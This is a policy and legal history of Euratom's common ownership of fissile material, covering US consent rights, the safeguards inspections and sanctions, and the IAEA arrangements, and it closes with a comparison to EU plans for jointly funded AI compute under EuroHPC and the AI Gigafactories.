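India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. In response, Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which took effect on 10 March 1978 and tightened the conditions for American nuclear exports. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a guide for Congress, list the requirements. A foreign partner must obtain American approval before it

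- reprocesses American material, or material produced from it
- enriches American material
- passes any of it to another country
- stores plutonium or highly enriched uranium that came from the United States.

These are consent rights, and they apply whoever owns the material. If a German utility burned American fuel, the rights would also cover the plutonium in the spent fuel, even though it had formed in Germany and belonged to the Community.

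The Community's existing agreement with the United States ran until the end of 1995 and did not require American permission for reprocessing within the Community. The Community therefore had no legal duty to accept the new terms, and France in particular opposed reopening the agreement. Britain and France also ran large reprocessing plants, whose customers would have needed American permission under the new terms.

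Congress anticipated this and gave the Community two years' grace, provided it agreed within 30 days to negotiate. The Community missed the deadline, and American fuel exports stopped in April 1978. They resumed that summer, after the Community agreed to talks.

The talks made little progress. After the two years ran out, the Act allowed the President to extend the grace period by 12 months at a time if ending cooperation would seriously harm American non-proliferation objectives or endanger national security. Carter signed the first extension in 1980, and he and his three successors signed one every year through 1995, sixteen in all. Each President in effect decided that cutting off Europe would do more harm than leaving it outside the new rules.

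The waivers gave the Community what it wanted, but only for a year at a time. A utility that loaded American fuel in 1985 would need to deal with the spent fuel well into the 1990s, and it could not know whether later presidents would keep renewing the waiver.

### A form of consent that both sides could sign

Formal negotiations began in 1992, three years before the old agreement expired. American law required a new agreement to include the consent rights unless the President exempted it. According to the European Commission's *Commission Communication to the Council Concerning the Conclusion of an Agreement*, Washington declined in June 1994 to grant an exemption, so the negotiators looked for a better form of advance consent.

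Washington may have refused because of the procedure Kerr and Nikitin describe. An ordinary agreement can take effect after a 90-day congressional review unless Congress passes a law against it, but an exempted agreement takes effect only if Congress passes a law approving it. To give Europe looser terms than the law required, Clinton would have had to win votes in both houses, where Republicans held majorities from January 1995.

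The compromise was to grant consent once, in advance, for a long period. *Renewal of EURATOM/US Agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation*, from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reports that talks between two European commissioners and an American under-secretary of state concluded the negotiations in July 1995. The two sides signed the agreement on 7 November.

The terms varied with the activity:

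| What a European company does with American material | Terms |
|---|---|
| Enriches it up to 20 per cent, irradiates it in a reactor or examines it afterwards | Freely allowed |
| Reprocesses it | Allowed in advance for the long term, but the United States can suspend this |
| Sends it to a country outside the Community | Allowed for the long term, under agreed procedures |

The first and third rows follow a summary by WISE, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. The second draws on GAO's *Proposed U.S.-EURATOM Agreement* (1996), a review by Congress's audit office, which concluded that the text met the legal requirements and preserved an American right to suspend consent. The relevant provisions used phrases such as "may proceed" instead of "consent" or "approval", and GAO accepted that these had the same effect. The Community could therefore describe its companies as free to reprocess,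 and the American government could tell Congress that it had given the approval the law required.

The President's submission in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Proposed Agreement for Cooperation in the Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (1995) shows that the arrangement was reciprocal. The United States needed European approval for the same activities with material that the Community supplied. This hardly constrained the Americans, who did not reprocess commercial fuel, but it let the Community present the deal as one between equals.

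Some American critics thought the administration had given away too much. Brookings' *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (2022) sets out the legal argument against long-term consent. Congress required approval for each partner's reprocessing, and on this reading it meant that power to stay with American officials, "not given away for the long-term". Under the law, officials must also give the greatest weight to whether the United States would have warning of a diversion well before a country could make a bomb. Nobody in 1995 could reliably judge that for 2020. The right to suspend consent partly answers this objection, but using it would mean a public quarrel with a whole group of allies, whereas an official deciding case by case can simply delay a decision.

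The Community also gained some privacy about where it held American nuclear material. In February 1996 GAO told Congress that, under an arrangement the two sides were developing, Euratom would report each year the total amount of American material held in the whole Community. The figures would not show how much was in each country or plant.

The old agreement expired on 31 December 1995, and the new one took effect on 12 April 1996. For more than three months in between, American companies could not lawfully export reactor fuel to any of the fifteen member states.

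### After April 2026

The agreement's initial thirty-year term ended on 12 April 2026, and the agreement most likely continues until 12 April 2031. Kerr and Nikitin's guide of 3 September 2026 describes the renewals as automatic and for five years each, and its list of agreements shows no termination. Under the terms reported by CORDIS, a party that wanted to leave at the end of the first term had to give six months' written notice, by about 12 October 2025. Neither side appears to have announced such a notice or the renewal, though the renewal needed no announcement.

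Extending the agreement spared both sides another review by Congress. It also kept the 1995 terms in place, although the Community has changed since then. Britain has left and its reprocessing plants have closed, so the advance consent for reprocessing now matters mainly for the French plant at La Hague and its customers.

Ending the agreement would not release the material already in Europe from American conditions. American law requires safeguards on exported material to continue indefinitely, so they would still apply to plutonium from American fuel loaded in 1997.

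### Can a member sign alone?

In the late 1970s the IAEA was drafting a convention on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage. Belgium thought the Community should take part and asked the Court of Justice under Article 103 whether member states could join without it. In Ruling 1/78, on 14 November 1978, the Court held that the states could join only if the Community joined too, for the matters within its own powers.

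The Court relied mainly on four parts of the treaty:

1. The Community is responsible for a nuclear common market, in which material moves freely. National rules on transport and protection could interfere with that.
2. It is responsible for supply, and the convention would affect the conditions under which material crossed borders.
3. Its safeguards exist to prevent diversion, and theft is a form of diversion.
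4. It owns special fissile material, whoever is using it, and so has an owner's interest in its protection.

Prosecuting and extraditing thieves remained a matter for the states. The Court added that the Community did not have to tell other countries exactly how it and its members divided their powers, only that they were divided. This let the Community settle the division later and change it without asking anyone outside.

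Ownership matters more in this case than in any other on Euratom, but the other three grounds seem strong enough without it, and they also cover natural uranium.

British ministers were alarmed. Tony Benn, the energy secretary, told the House of Commons on 11 December 1978 that he was anxious about one possible reading of the treaty, under which "the Euratom Agency" owned all special fissile material (Hansard). He said this would have "very serious consequences indeed". Article 86 does put this material under common ownership, though the owner is the Community rather than the Agency, and it had applied in Britain since 1973. Benn also said he had told Guido Brunner, the European energy commissioner, that some of Brunner's interpretations of the supply chapter were "wholly unrealistic". Another Labour MP, Frank Hooley, thought the ruling would move the policing of nuclear sites to Brussels.

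Five weeks later Benn gave a calmer written answer (Hansard, 1979). He accepted that the Community had to be associated with member states in the convention, but maintained that Britain was responsible for protecting material on its own territory. He also noted that nobody had proposed changing the safeguards regulation. The Community joined the convention in 1991, alongside its members.

The episode is good evidence that common ownership had little effect on Britain. A minister responsible for one of the largest civil plutonium stocks in the world had spent years in the job without having to think about who owned it.

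### Canada and Australia

Canada signed its first agreement with the Community in October 1959. After India's nuclear test, it demanded stricter terms, including a say over reprocessing, and stopped uranium shipments to the Community at the start of 1977. Deliveries resumed about a year later under an interim arrangement, and the two sides agreed on a longer-term one in 1981. Canada also cut off Japan over the same demands, so negotiating as a group did not protect the Europeans from an embargo.

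Australia made an agreement with the Community in 1981 that included advance consent to reprocessing, and a new agreement took effect in 2012. Canadian and Australian conditions, like the American rules, apply to the uranium through each stage of processing. A batch of plutonium at La Hague can therefore belong to the Community, be available for a Dutch utility to use, and need Australian permission before it leaves for another continent.

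### Would each country have done as well alone?

Japan is the best comparison. It was a close American ally with a large nuclear industry, no weapons and little uranium of its own, much like West Germany. But Japan's agreement already gave the United States a say over reprocessing. In 1977 the Carter administration made Japan negotiate before it could start its reprocessing plant at Tokai. Japan also needed American approval to send spent fuel to Britain. Its request of August 1978 was the first test of the procedure in the new Act, and it went on making such requests until 1988.

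A German utility could send spent American fuel to La Hague without asking Washington, while Japanese fuel needed permission to go to the same plant. The Community kept this advantage for eighteen years.

The Community's advantage over Japan was smaller once both had long-term consent:

| Partner | What the United States agreed to in advance | From |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, Sweden and Finland, separately | Sending spent fuel to named plants in England or France for reprocessing, for 30 years | Mid-1980s |
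| Japan | Sending spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing and shipping the plutonium home, for 30 years | 1988 |
| Euratom | Reprocessing, enrichment up to 20 per cent and many transfers, for 30 years and then in five-year periods | 1996 |
| India | Reprocessing only in new national plants under IAEA safeguards, with a new arrangement for any further plant | 2010 |

GAO describes the Nordic approvals, and Kerr and Nikitin describe the Japanese and Indian ones. The United Arab Emirates accepted much less favorable terms in 2009, when it gave up enrichment and reprocessing.

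Three small Nordic countries obtained 30-year advance approvals a decade before the Community did. In his *Message to the Congress Transmitting the EURATOM-United States Nuclear Energy Cooperation Agreement*, Clinton (1995) said the agreements with Japan and the Nordic countries had similar features. Sweden and Finland, which had joined the Community in January 1995, gave up their separate agreements when the Community's new one took effect.

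The Community's terms were still somewhat better than Japan's, because companies could move American material between member countries without new approvals. A Belgian utility could have fuel enriched in the Netherlands, burned at home and reprocessed in France. Japan needed American consent to export the material for any step done abroad, even if that consent came in advance.

It is harder to say how much of this came from negotiating together. Britain and France had nuclear weapons, their own reprocessing plants and, by the end of the 1970s, a share in new European enrichment plants. The United States would have struggled to impose its terms on either alone. West Germany, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands had less to bargain with and probably gained most from the Community, because Washington could not cut them off without cutting off Britain and France too. Without the Community, American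 officials would have seen West Germany much as they saw Japan, and it might have had to ask permission in the same way.

Acting together also had drawbacks. French objections in 1978 stopped deliveries to every member, including those that would have agreed to talks immediately. When one agreement lapsed in early 1996, fifteen countries lost their legal basis for importing American fuel.

Common ownership mattered most at the start. In 1958 the United States could sell to a single buyer that both owned and controlled the fuel, which was more than the State Department had asked for two years before. Mathijsen thought ownership had two other legal effects. If someone moved material out of the Community without authorisation, the Community could reclaim it as its owner. And because Community property is immune from seizure, national courts and authorities could not take the fuel without the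 Court of Justice's permission. Both would reassure a foreign supplier, although the Agency's control of exports made the right to reclaim material less necessary.

After 1964 American companies could own nuclear fuel, and the US government no longer had a reason to want foreign fuel to be publicly owned. Its 1978 demands concerned what people did with the material. The Community's ownership did not exempt it from these demands, and Japan obtained advance consent from the United States in 1988 without sharing ownership with anyone. The Community could negotiate as one party because it had common inspectors and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts.

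## Did common ownership shape national programmes, or did inspection do the work?

The Community had owned the enriched uranium in its members' reactors for 36 years when Austria, Finland and Sweden agreed to join in 1994. In a joint declaration attached to the accession treaty, the governments acknowledged that each state decides for itself whether to produce nuclear energy and what to do with its spent fuel. It is hard to find a national decision that common ownership changed, and much easier to find effects of inspection.

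### Reactors and enrichment plants

| Decision | Who made it | Who owned the plants | The Community's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| France adopts reactors that burn enriched uranium, 1969 | President Georges Pompidou's government | EDF, the state power company | Owned the new fuel but had no say |
| Urenco, 1970 | The British, Dutch and West German governments | One shareholder from each country, with a third each | Owned what the plants enriched for Community customers |
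| Eurodif, 1973 | The French government and partners in Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden | A company led by the CEA | As for Urenco |
| Reprocessing at La Hague, from the 1960s | The French government and the CEA | The CEA, then its subsidiary Cogema | Owned the plutonium from members' fuel and could veto the chemical techniques |
| THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield, 1978 | The British government and Parliament | British Nuclear Fuels, then state-owned | As for La Hague |

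If ownership of the fuel affected anyone's choice of reactor, it should have done so in France. French engineers designed their first power reactors for natural uranium, which EDF could own outright. American designs needed enriched uranium, which would belong to the Community and at first would have to come from the United States. The CEA defended the French design, while EDF wanted the American one because it expected cheaper electricity. They argued about cost, national technology and dependence on the Americans, but ownership of the fuel does not seem to have come up.

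Common ownership would most plausibly have led to common plants in enrichment. France had wanted a joint plant in 1956, and by the late 1960s several governments wanted an alternative to American enrichment. Yet West Germany and the Netherlands chose Britain as their partner, three years before it joined the Community. Under the Treaty of Almelo of 4 March 1970, the three countries developed centrifuges together through Urenco. A committee of the three governments supervises the business and decides unanimously, so each can veto exports of the technology.

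France preferred the older method of pumping gas through barriers and set up Eurodif as a rival. Its partners included Spain and Sweden, which were then outside the Community, and when Sweden pulled out, Iran took an indirect stake of about 10 per cent. After the 1979 revolution Iran claimed a share of the enriched uranium, but France never delivered any. France could refuse because the plant was on its territory and it controlled exports. The Community's title would not have covered uranium that the plant enriched for Iran from Iranian material.

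Either group could have asked the Council to make its company a joint undertaking under the Euratom Treaty, but neither did. In 1973 the Council set up a committee to study a common approach to enrichment, while the two companies continued with their competing plants.

### Reprocessing and the plutonium it left

Eurochemic, at Mol in Belgium, was the most international reprocessing plant in Europe, but it was not a Euratom project either. It belonged to thirteen countries working through the OECD's nuclear agency. It opened in 1966 and stopped reprocessing in 1974. The big plants that followed in France and Britain were national, though foreign utilities helped pay for them through long-term contracts.

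West German utilities planned a large reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria but gave it up in 1989, after years of protest, because reprocessing in France was cheaper. By 2005, when shipments ended, German operators had sent some 6,670 tonnes of spent fuel to reprocessing plants, according to *Repatriation of radioactive waste from reprocessing*, a page from Germany's federal office for nuclear waste safety (BASE). Around 1 per cent of that fuel was plutonium, which comes to more than 60 tonnes. The Community owned this plutonium, but the utilities decided where to send the fuel and the German parliament decided when they had to stop.

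Custody of plutonium inside Germany was a national matter too. The federal government must take charge of nuclear fuel that nobody has a valid licence to hold. BASE, the federal office that now has this duty, has rented storage space near Lubmin on the Baltic coast for emergencies. It expects larger quantities would at first stay where they were, and it would be responsible for their safety.

The factory at Hanau that turned plutonium into reactor fuel closed in the 1990s, largely because of politics in the state of Hesse. The Community owned the plutonium there, and its treaty required it to promote nuclear industry, but it could not keep the factory open.

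Britain accumulated the most civil plutonium. Its stock reached about 140 tonnes, and in January 2025 the government decided to turn it into a solid, rock-like material for burial, according to WISE Uranium Project's *Uranium Enrichment and Fuel Fabrication*, which quotes a BBC report. The Community had owned most of this plutonium for decades, but its ownership did not stop the stock from growing, and by the time Britain decided what to do with the plutonium, the British holders owned it.

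### How Euratom's inspectors work

Articles 77 to 83 of the treaty, in EUR-Lex's consolidated text, set up the safeguards system. Under Article 77 the Commission must satisfy itself that nobody diverts ores, source materials or special fissile materials from the use they have declared, and that users respect the supply rules and promises made to foreign suppliers. It does this in four ways:

- **Declarations.** Anyone who builds or runs a nuclear plant must give the Commission its basic technical characteristics. The Commission must also approve the chemical techniques for reprocessing, as far as safeguards require.
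- **Records.** Operators must keep accounts of all the material they use, produce or transport.
- **Inspection.** Inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people they need. The Commission consults a government once, before an inspector's first assignment there, and officials who accompany inspectors may not delay them.
- **Sanctions.** These are a warning, the loss of financial or technical help, up to four months under an outside administrator, and the withdrawal of some or all of the material.

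If someone opposes an inspection, the Commission asks the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. In an emergency the Commission can issue the order itself and get approval afterwards. The government concerned must then ensure that the inspectors get in.

The system relies on a simple sum for each part of a plant:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

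Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 400, ships 380 and then measures 1,015 in stock. Its records imply 1,020, so 5 kilograms are unaccounted for. Inspectors have to judge whether the gap comes from theft, a clerical mistake or ordinary error in weighing and sampling.

Early on, measurement errors were too large for accounts alone to give much assurance, so inspectors also had to visit plants and count items. *Die internationale Kontrolle der europäischen Atomindustrie* (1973), a study in a German international law journal, put the error at 2 per cent at the time of the debate over the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On a stock of 5,000 kilograms, that is 100 kilograms, and the study gives 2 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb.

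In 1971, only 60 staff supervised about 360 installations, which sent in some 3,000 reports a month. The reports covered about 12,500 tonnes of natural uranium, 15 tonnes of enriched uranium and one tonne of plutonium. The Community could own only the enriched uranium and plutonium, so well over 99 per cent of the material its inspectors tracked, by weight, belonged to someone else.

Article 83 sanctions apply only to companies and other holders of material, not to governments. When a government is at fault, the Commission can issue a directive with a deadline under Article 82 and then go straight to the Court of Justice. It did this in 2004 over B30, an old storage pond at Sellafield. Britain had until 1 June to respond to the directive. The European energy commissioner, Loyola de Palacio, said the reply had "no clear timetable, no detail" and no money, according to The Irish Times' *Commission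 to take UK to court over Sellafield*.

### The uranium that left by mistake

The harshest known sanction followed an accident in the West German town of Lingen. Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF) made reactor fuel there from uranium that its American parent sent from Richland, in Washington state. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) describes the accident.

On 8 May 1990 workers moved a pallet with two containers into the plant to remove one box of uranium pellets. They then put the pallet outside by mistake, near the store for empty containers, with three boxes still on it. The boxes weighed 147 kilograms in all and held uranium enriched to between 2.7 and 3.95 per cent.

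Three days later another employee was loading 72 empty containers for Richland. He saw radiation labels on the two containers, assumed they were out of date, and replaced them with labels for empty containers. An ordinary lorry took the containers to Luxembourg airport, and a cargo plane flew them to Seattle. Staff at Richland found the uranium on 15 May in a routine radiation check. ANF told the Commission's inspectors the next day and the Supply Agency the day after.

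The Commission accepted that nobody had meant to divert anything, but thought a warning too mild, so it put the company under an administrator for four months, for safeguards matters only. The administrator could see every document, enter every office and give orders to the management. The Commission said the uranium could easily be enriched further and called the quantity significant, but the boxes held about 4.5 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 75 kilograms, in uranium of this kind, as roughly the amount needed for a first bomb.

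ANF went to court in October 1990, which automatically suspended the sanction, but it told the judges that it did not object to the administrators finishing their work. On 7 December the full court ordered immediate enforcement, two weeks before the four months ended. The Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) notes that ANF had received more than 350 consignments since 1979 and returned the empty containers each time without such an error. It also notes that ANF did not know the uranium was gone until others told it.

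ANF argued that its infringement had already ended and that the sanction was disproportionate. The Court of Justice rejected both arguments in *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) 21 January 1993* (1993).

The Commission based its decision on the safeguards chapter, its own accounting regulation and its general duty to prevent diversion. It never mentioned ownership, and did not need to establish whether it or an American company owned the uranium. Inspection did not work especially well either, since the recipient, rather than the inspectors, found the material. But inspection gave the Commission a way to make the inspected company change how it worked, which ownership would not have done.

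The Commission numbered this case 001, so it was probably the first formal sanction in more than thirty years of safeguards. The later ones were milder:

- The UK Atomic Energy Authority received a warning over its site at Dounreay in Scotland in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* (1992). It had to correct its accounting before the plant could resume normal operations, a minister told Parliament (Hansard (1992)).
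- Sellafield received a warning in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006* (2006) for poor accounting and reporting, including at THORP. The Commission did not find that anyone had lost or diverted material. It repealed the decision on 3 August 2009, as the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r* (2010), a Polish summary, records.
- A Portuguese research centre received a warning in the European Commission's *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802 of 10 June 2021* (2021) because it had no reliable system for reporting its complete inventory.

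The Sellafield case followed a leak at THORP. In April 2005 the operator found that a broken pipe had spilled 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel, containing about 160 kilograms of plutonium, into a sealed room, probably over several months. The Community presumably owned much of that plutonium, but it responded as a regulator, by warning the operator about its bookkeeping.

There is no known case in which the Commission has withdrawn material from a holder.

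### The power to call in surplus plutonium

Article 80 comes closest to giving Euratom custody of the material it owns. The Commission may require holders to deposit special fissile material with the Agency, or in another store that the Commission can supervise, but only if they recovered it or obtained it as a by-product and are neither using it nor about to use it. Britain's plutonium would have been an obvious candidate for such an order.

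The Commission appears never to have used its power to order holders to deposit plutonium. The Agency has no store of its own, and the treaty would have let holders keep the plutonium in their stores at La Hague and Sellafield, which the inspectors already supervised, so an order might have changed very little. The Commission must also return deposited material as soon as the holder asks for it.

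The power does not depend on ownership. The IAEA's 1956 statute contains an almost identical one for material in projects under its safeguards, although the IAEA does not own the material. From 1978 to 1982, governments discussed how to use that power in talks on an international plutonium store, but they could not agree. They evidently objected more to someone else holding their plutonium than to someone else owning it.

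### Two sets of inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect on 5 March 1970 and required members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection. France stayed out. The Community's other five members faced a second set of inspectors doing much the same job, at considerable cost to their industries. The alternative was to let the IAEA replace Euratom's inspectors, which, according to the 1973 German study, would certainly have destroyed the Community, already in a deep crisis.

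The Commission advised the five to sign the new treaty, but to ratify it only after an agreement with the IAEA had secured the future of Euratom's system. East German critics called this an attempt to keep a loophole for making weapons. They were partly right, because Euratom's own rules did not forbid a declared military use. According to Oireachtas records, the Irish government said in 1997 that Euratom "was not founded as a non-proliferation organization". But the five were also giving up weapons under the new treaty.

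The IAEA's model agreement offered a way out. Under it, each state keeps its own system of accounts and controls, and the IAEA checks that system. Finland signed the first such agreement on 11 June 1971. The Community's negotiators adopted the model but substituted Euratom's controls for the national ones. Talks began in November 1971, and on 5 April 1973 the Community and seven member states (the five, plus Denmark and Ireland) signed the agreement with the IAEA in Brussels. It took effect on 21 February 1977.

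Companies report to the Commission, which passes the figures to the IAEA. The IAEA draws its own conclusions from these figures and from measurements it makes, mostly while Euratom's inspectors are on site. The arrangement was slow to change. The European Commission (1979) noted that nobody had reviewed the detailed rules and methods since experts worked them out in 1971 and 1972, although the agreement called for a review. In 1992 the Commission and the IAEA agreed to share equipment and divide up tasks to avoid duplicating work. Since 2004, an additional protocol has given the IAEA wider access so it can look for undeclared activities.

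In the preamble, the member states explained the Community's role by citing the powers they had given its institutions and its task of preventing diversion. Both would have been the same without common ownership.

### Inspection without pooled title

Natural uranium and foreign customers' fuel allow a comparison inside the Community, because inspectors treat them much like material the Community owns.

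| Material | Who inspects it | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium at a German plant | Euratom and the IAEA | The company |
| Enriched uranium at a German power station | Euratom and the IAEA | The Community |
| A Dutch utility's plutonium at La Hague | Euratom | The Community |
| A Japanese utility's plutonium at La Hague | Euratom | The utility |
| Plutonium in Japan | The IAEA and Japan's own inspectors | The utility or a Japanese public body |

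The Dutch and Japanese plutonium came out of the same plant at La Hague, where inspectors checked it under the same rules. The Agency did not use its option on the Dutch plutonium and left it with the utility. Each customer's access to its plutonium depended on its reprocessing contract, the French government's cooperation and, for American fuel, the conditions the United States imposed.

Japan built a nuclear industry much like West Germany's without sharing ownership of its fissile material. It has its own enrichment plant, has been building a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho since 1993, and owns about 45 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it held in Britain and France. So countries accumulated plutonium both with and without pooled title.

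When Sweden and Finland joined Euratom in January 1995, their special fissile material became Community property, but little else changed. Both already had nuclear power stations, had given up nuclear weapons, and accepted IAEA inspection through national agreements. They also came under Euratom's inspectors and Supply Agency, and moved from their national agreements to Euratom's 1973 agreement with the IAEA.

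The Swedish and Finnish programmes continued under national control. The Swedish government closed the two reactors at Barsebäck in 1999 and 2005 under a national law. The Finnish parliament approved a fifth reactor in 2002, a year after endorsing a plan to bury spent fuel in the bedrock at Olkiluoto. That fuel contains plutonium owned by the Community, which had no vote on the decision to put it permanently out of reach.

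These comparisons show that inspection can work without pooled title, and that pooled title does not take decisions about nuclear power away from governments. They are much weaker evidence about whether title restrains a government that wants a bomb. By 1995 Sweden and Finland no longer wanted one, and Japan had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976. West Germany in 1958 was the harder test, but there is no similar country with inspection and without common title to compare it with. Each member state also came under common title, the Agency and inspection at the same time, so nobody can observe the effect of title on its own.

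### What title may have added

The best argument that common ownership mattered concerns the Community's first years. Few governments had then let an outside body inspect their entire civil nuclear industry, and an owner needs no special justification to check on its property. *Die internationale Kontrolle der europäischen Atomindustrie* defends a version of this view. It accepts that the Community's ownership has no economic content, but argues that ownership makes inspection much easier by making the use of fuel transparent, and so can fairly be called a mere right of control.

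The study adds that this works only if the supply system stays intact. The French case suggests otherwise, since inspectors found the contracts the CEA had kept from the Agency.

The Community's ownership of fissile material also helped it somewhat in external relations, with the United States in 1958 and in the Court's Ruling 1/78, though it was one reason among several in both cases.

Common ownership might also have discouraged hoarding. A French government that held German and Dutch plutonium at La Hague could not claim it for France, because the Community owned it, and a state that nationalised its power companies would not have acquired their enriched uranium. This argument is reasonable but untested, because Europe has had surpluses of uranium and plutonium for most of the Community's history, and no member has had much reason to seize another's.

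If the Council had abolished the ownership chapter in, say, 1975, inspectors would have kept the same access to the same records, and the Commission could still have sanctioned ANF in 1990. Drafters would have had to reword the Agency's option and a few other clauses. If governments had abolished the safeguards chapter instead, the Community would also have lost its title to the material.

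## Who owns the chips in current plans for shared AI compute?

Training an advanced AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Compute means these chips and the data centres that house them. European governments already own some compute jointly through an EU body, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. For their largest programme, the AI Gigafactories, they plan to buy computing time and let private companies own the chips. The United States and several allies coordinate chip supply through a looser pact, Pax Silica, which owns nothing.

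| | EuroHPC supercomputers | AI Gigafactories | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds title? | EuroHPC, alone or with others | The consortium that builds the site | Each buyer of chips |
| Who has possession? | A host organisation in a member state | The consortium | Each buyer, or its data centre |
| Who allocates use? | EuroHPC for the Union's share of time, the host states for the rest | The consortium, except for time that public buyers have paid for | Each owner |
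| Who negotiates with suppliers? | Mostly EuroHPC | The consortium, which may use contracts that EuroHPC has arranged | Each buyer |
| Who can leave? | Any member, on six months' notice | Public commitments run for at least five years | Any participant |

### Supercomputers with a European owner

The EU created EuroHPC in 2018 to buy supercomputers and replaced its founding rules with a new regulation in 2021. EuroHPC's members are the EU, about thirty countries and two industry associations.

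To get a supercomputer, a government proposes a host, such as a national computing centre, and promises to pay whatever the Union does not. EuroHPC's Governing Board chooses among the applicants and signs a hosting agreement. EuroHPC then usually selects the supplier and buys the machine, and the host runs it. Title depends on the type of machine:

| Type | Owner | Most the Union pays | Most time the Union gets |
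|---|---|---|---|
| High-end | EuroHPC | 50% of buying and running costs | 50% |
| Mid-range | EuroHPC and the host states, jointly | 35% of buying and running costs | 35% |
| Industrial, for companies | EuroHPC, usually with private partners | 35% of buying costs | 35% |

EuroHPC owns high-end machines outright, but its share of their computing time equals the Union's share of the cost. If a machine costs €400 million to buy and run and the Union pays €160 million, EuroHPC controls 40 per cent of its time. The states that paid the rest divide the other 60 per cent as they like. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, is a machine of this type.

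EuroHPC gives most of the Union's computing time free of charge to public bodies, publicly funded research and small companies. Commercial users can buy up to a fifth of it at market prices. The machines are mainly for civilian work, but the Union can demand direct access in an emergency or for anything it considers essential to its security and defence.

As owner, EuroHPC can also sell a high-end machine, scrap it or transfer it to the host once the machine is at least five years old. If EuroHPC transfers it, the host must pay the machine's remaining value. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so this right is worth much less than ownership of a building.

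The Union has half the votes on the Governing Board. Decisions about buying and running a particular machine need 75 per cent of all votes, and the states' half is divided by how much each contributed to that machine. The Union can therefore block any such decision, and so can any state or group of states that made more than half of the states' contributions. These powers come from paying for the machine, so the Union would have them even if the host held title.

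A member can leave EuroHPC on six months' notice but remains bound by obligations it took on before giving notice. If a host country left, EuroHPC would presumably still own the machine, but the machine would be in that country and run by one of its institutions.

### Buying time instead of machines

EuroHPC also runs a network of AI Factories, which combine supercomputers with help for start-ups and researchers. In slides for prospective bidders, EuroHPC JU counted 19 of them in 16 countries, for an investment of €2.6 billion. In *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025, the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations argued that the programme "lacks the scale and concentration needed for frontier AI development". It calculated that the €400 million limit for one AI Factory would buy about 5,000 of Nvidia's best systems, while companies such as OpenAI were building clusters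 with more than 100,000.

EU governments partly agreed, acknowledging in the preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) that even the most advanced AI Factories would mainly develop mid-range models. The next generation of leading models would need at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful factory has. The regulation therefore gave EuroHPC a legal basis for supporting larger sites, called gigafactories.

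A private or mixed consortium builds and runs each gigafactory. The Union contributes up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states must at least match this. The consortium pays the rest and all the running costs. If the equipment cost €5.9 billion, for example, the Union could pay €1 billion and the states another €1 billion, and together they would get about a third of the computing time.

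Under the regulation, EuroHPC can take the Union's share either by owning, for at least five years, the part of the equipment that the Union paid for, or by committing to buy computing time of the same value. When it invited bids on 30 July 2026, EuroHPC chose to buy time. Under EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the public buyers "will acquire AI compute access time" from the consortia. The consortia, or perhaps whoever finances them, will own the chips.

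EuroHPC probably gave up little by this choice. Under either option the public share of time depends on the money paid, and a public buyer without title does not have to dispose of old chips. The regulation also gives public funders a veto that does not depend on title. A body made up of the Commission and the paying states must approve in advance:

- access for users from outside the EU who might raise security or strategic concerns
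- major changes to the gigafactory's finances or control, including moving critical equipment out of the EU
- any significant change in its strategic purpose.

The company that represents a consortium must have its headquarters in the EU and be under European control. EuroHPC can restrict or exclude foreign partners on security grounds, but in principle not those from countries that have signed a cooperation agreement. The German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) thought these rules might be too loose and asked EuroHPC to reject any consortium in which non-European cloud companies had a dominant or controlling position. Even if a European company owned all the chips in a gigafactory, it could still depend on an American company to operate the site.

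EuroHPC may also negotiate framework contracts for scarce components such as advanced AI processors, and the consortia can choose to buy through these. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help future consortia get hardware, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. These arrangements could give European buyers some of the bargaining power of a single customer, but unlike Euratom's Supply Agency, EuroHPC has no exclusive right to conclude supply contracts.

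### Where the gigafactories stand in December 2026

No gigafactory exists yet, and EuroHPC has not chosen any consortium. The European Commission had planned to open the call in the first quarter of 2026, but EuroHPC opened it at the end of July with a deadline of 12 November. EuroHPC has since extended the deadline several times, and bids are now due on 30 December for the larger sites and 4 February 2027 for the smaller ones. The Commission expects to choose winners in early 2027 and to start construction that year. When the call opened, the sites were meant to be operating by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

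Eighteen of the 27 EU members have signed the agreement to buy computing time together, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. France, Germany and Italy have signed, but Euratom's other three founders, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, have not.

The Commission hopes for more than €30 billion of investment, including up to €10 billion of public money, half from the EU and half from the states. Most of the EU's half is uncertain. Quartz (2026) gives the maximum contributions per site:

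| | Sites | First phase, per site | Second phase, per site | Total EU money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Up to 4 | €100m | €400m | €2bn |
| Larger | Up to 3 | €200m | €800m | €3bn |
| All | Up to 7 | €1bn in total | €4bn in total | €5bn |

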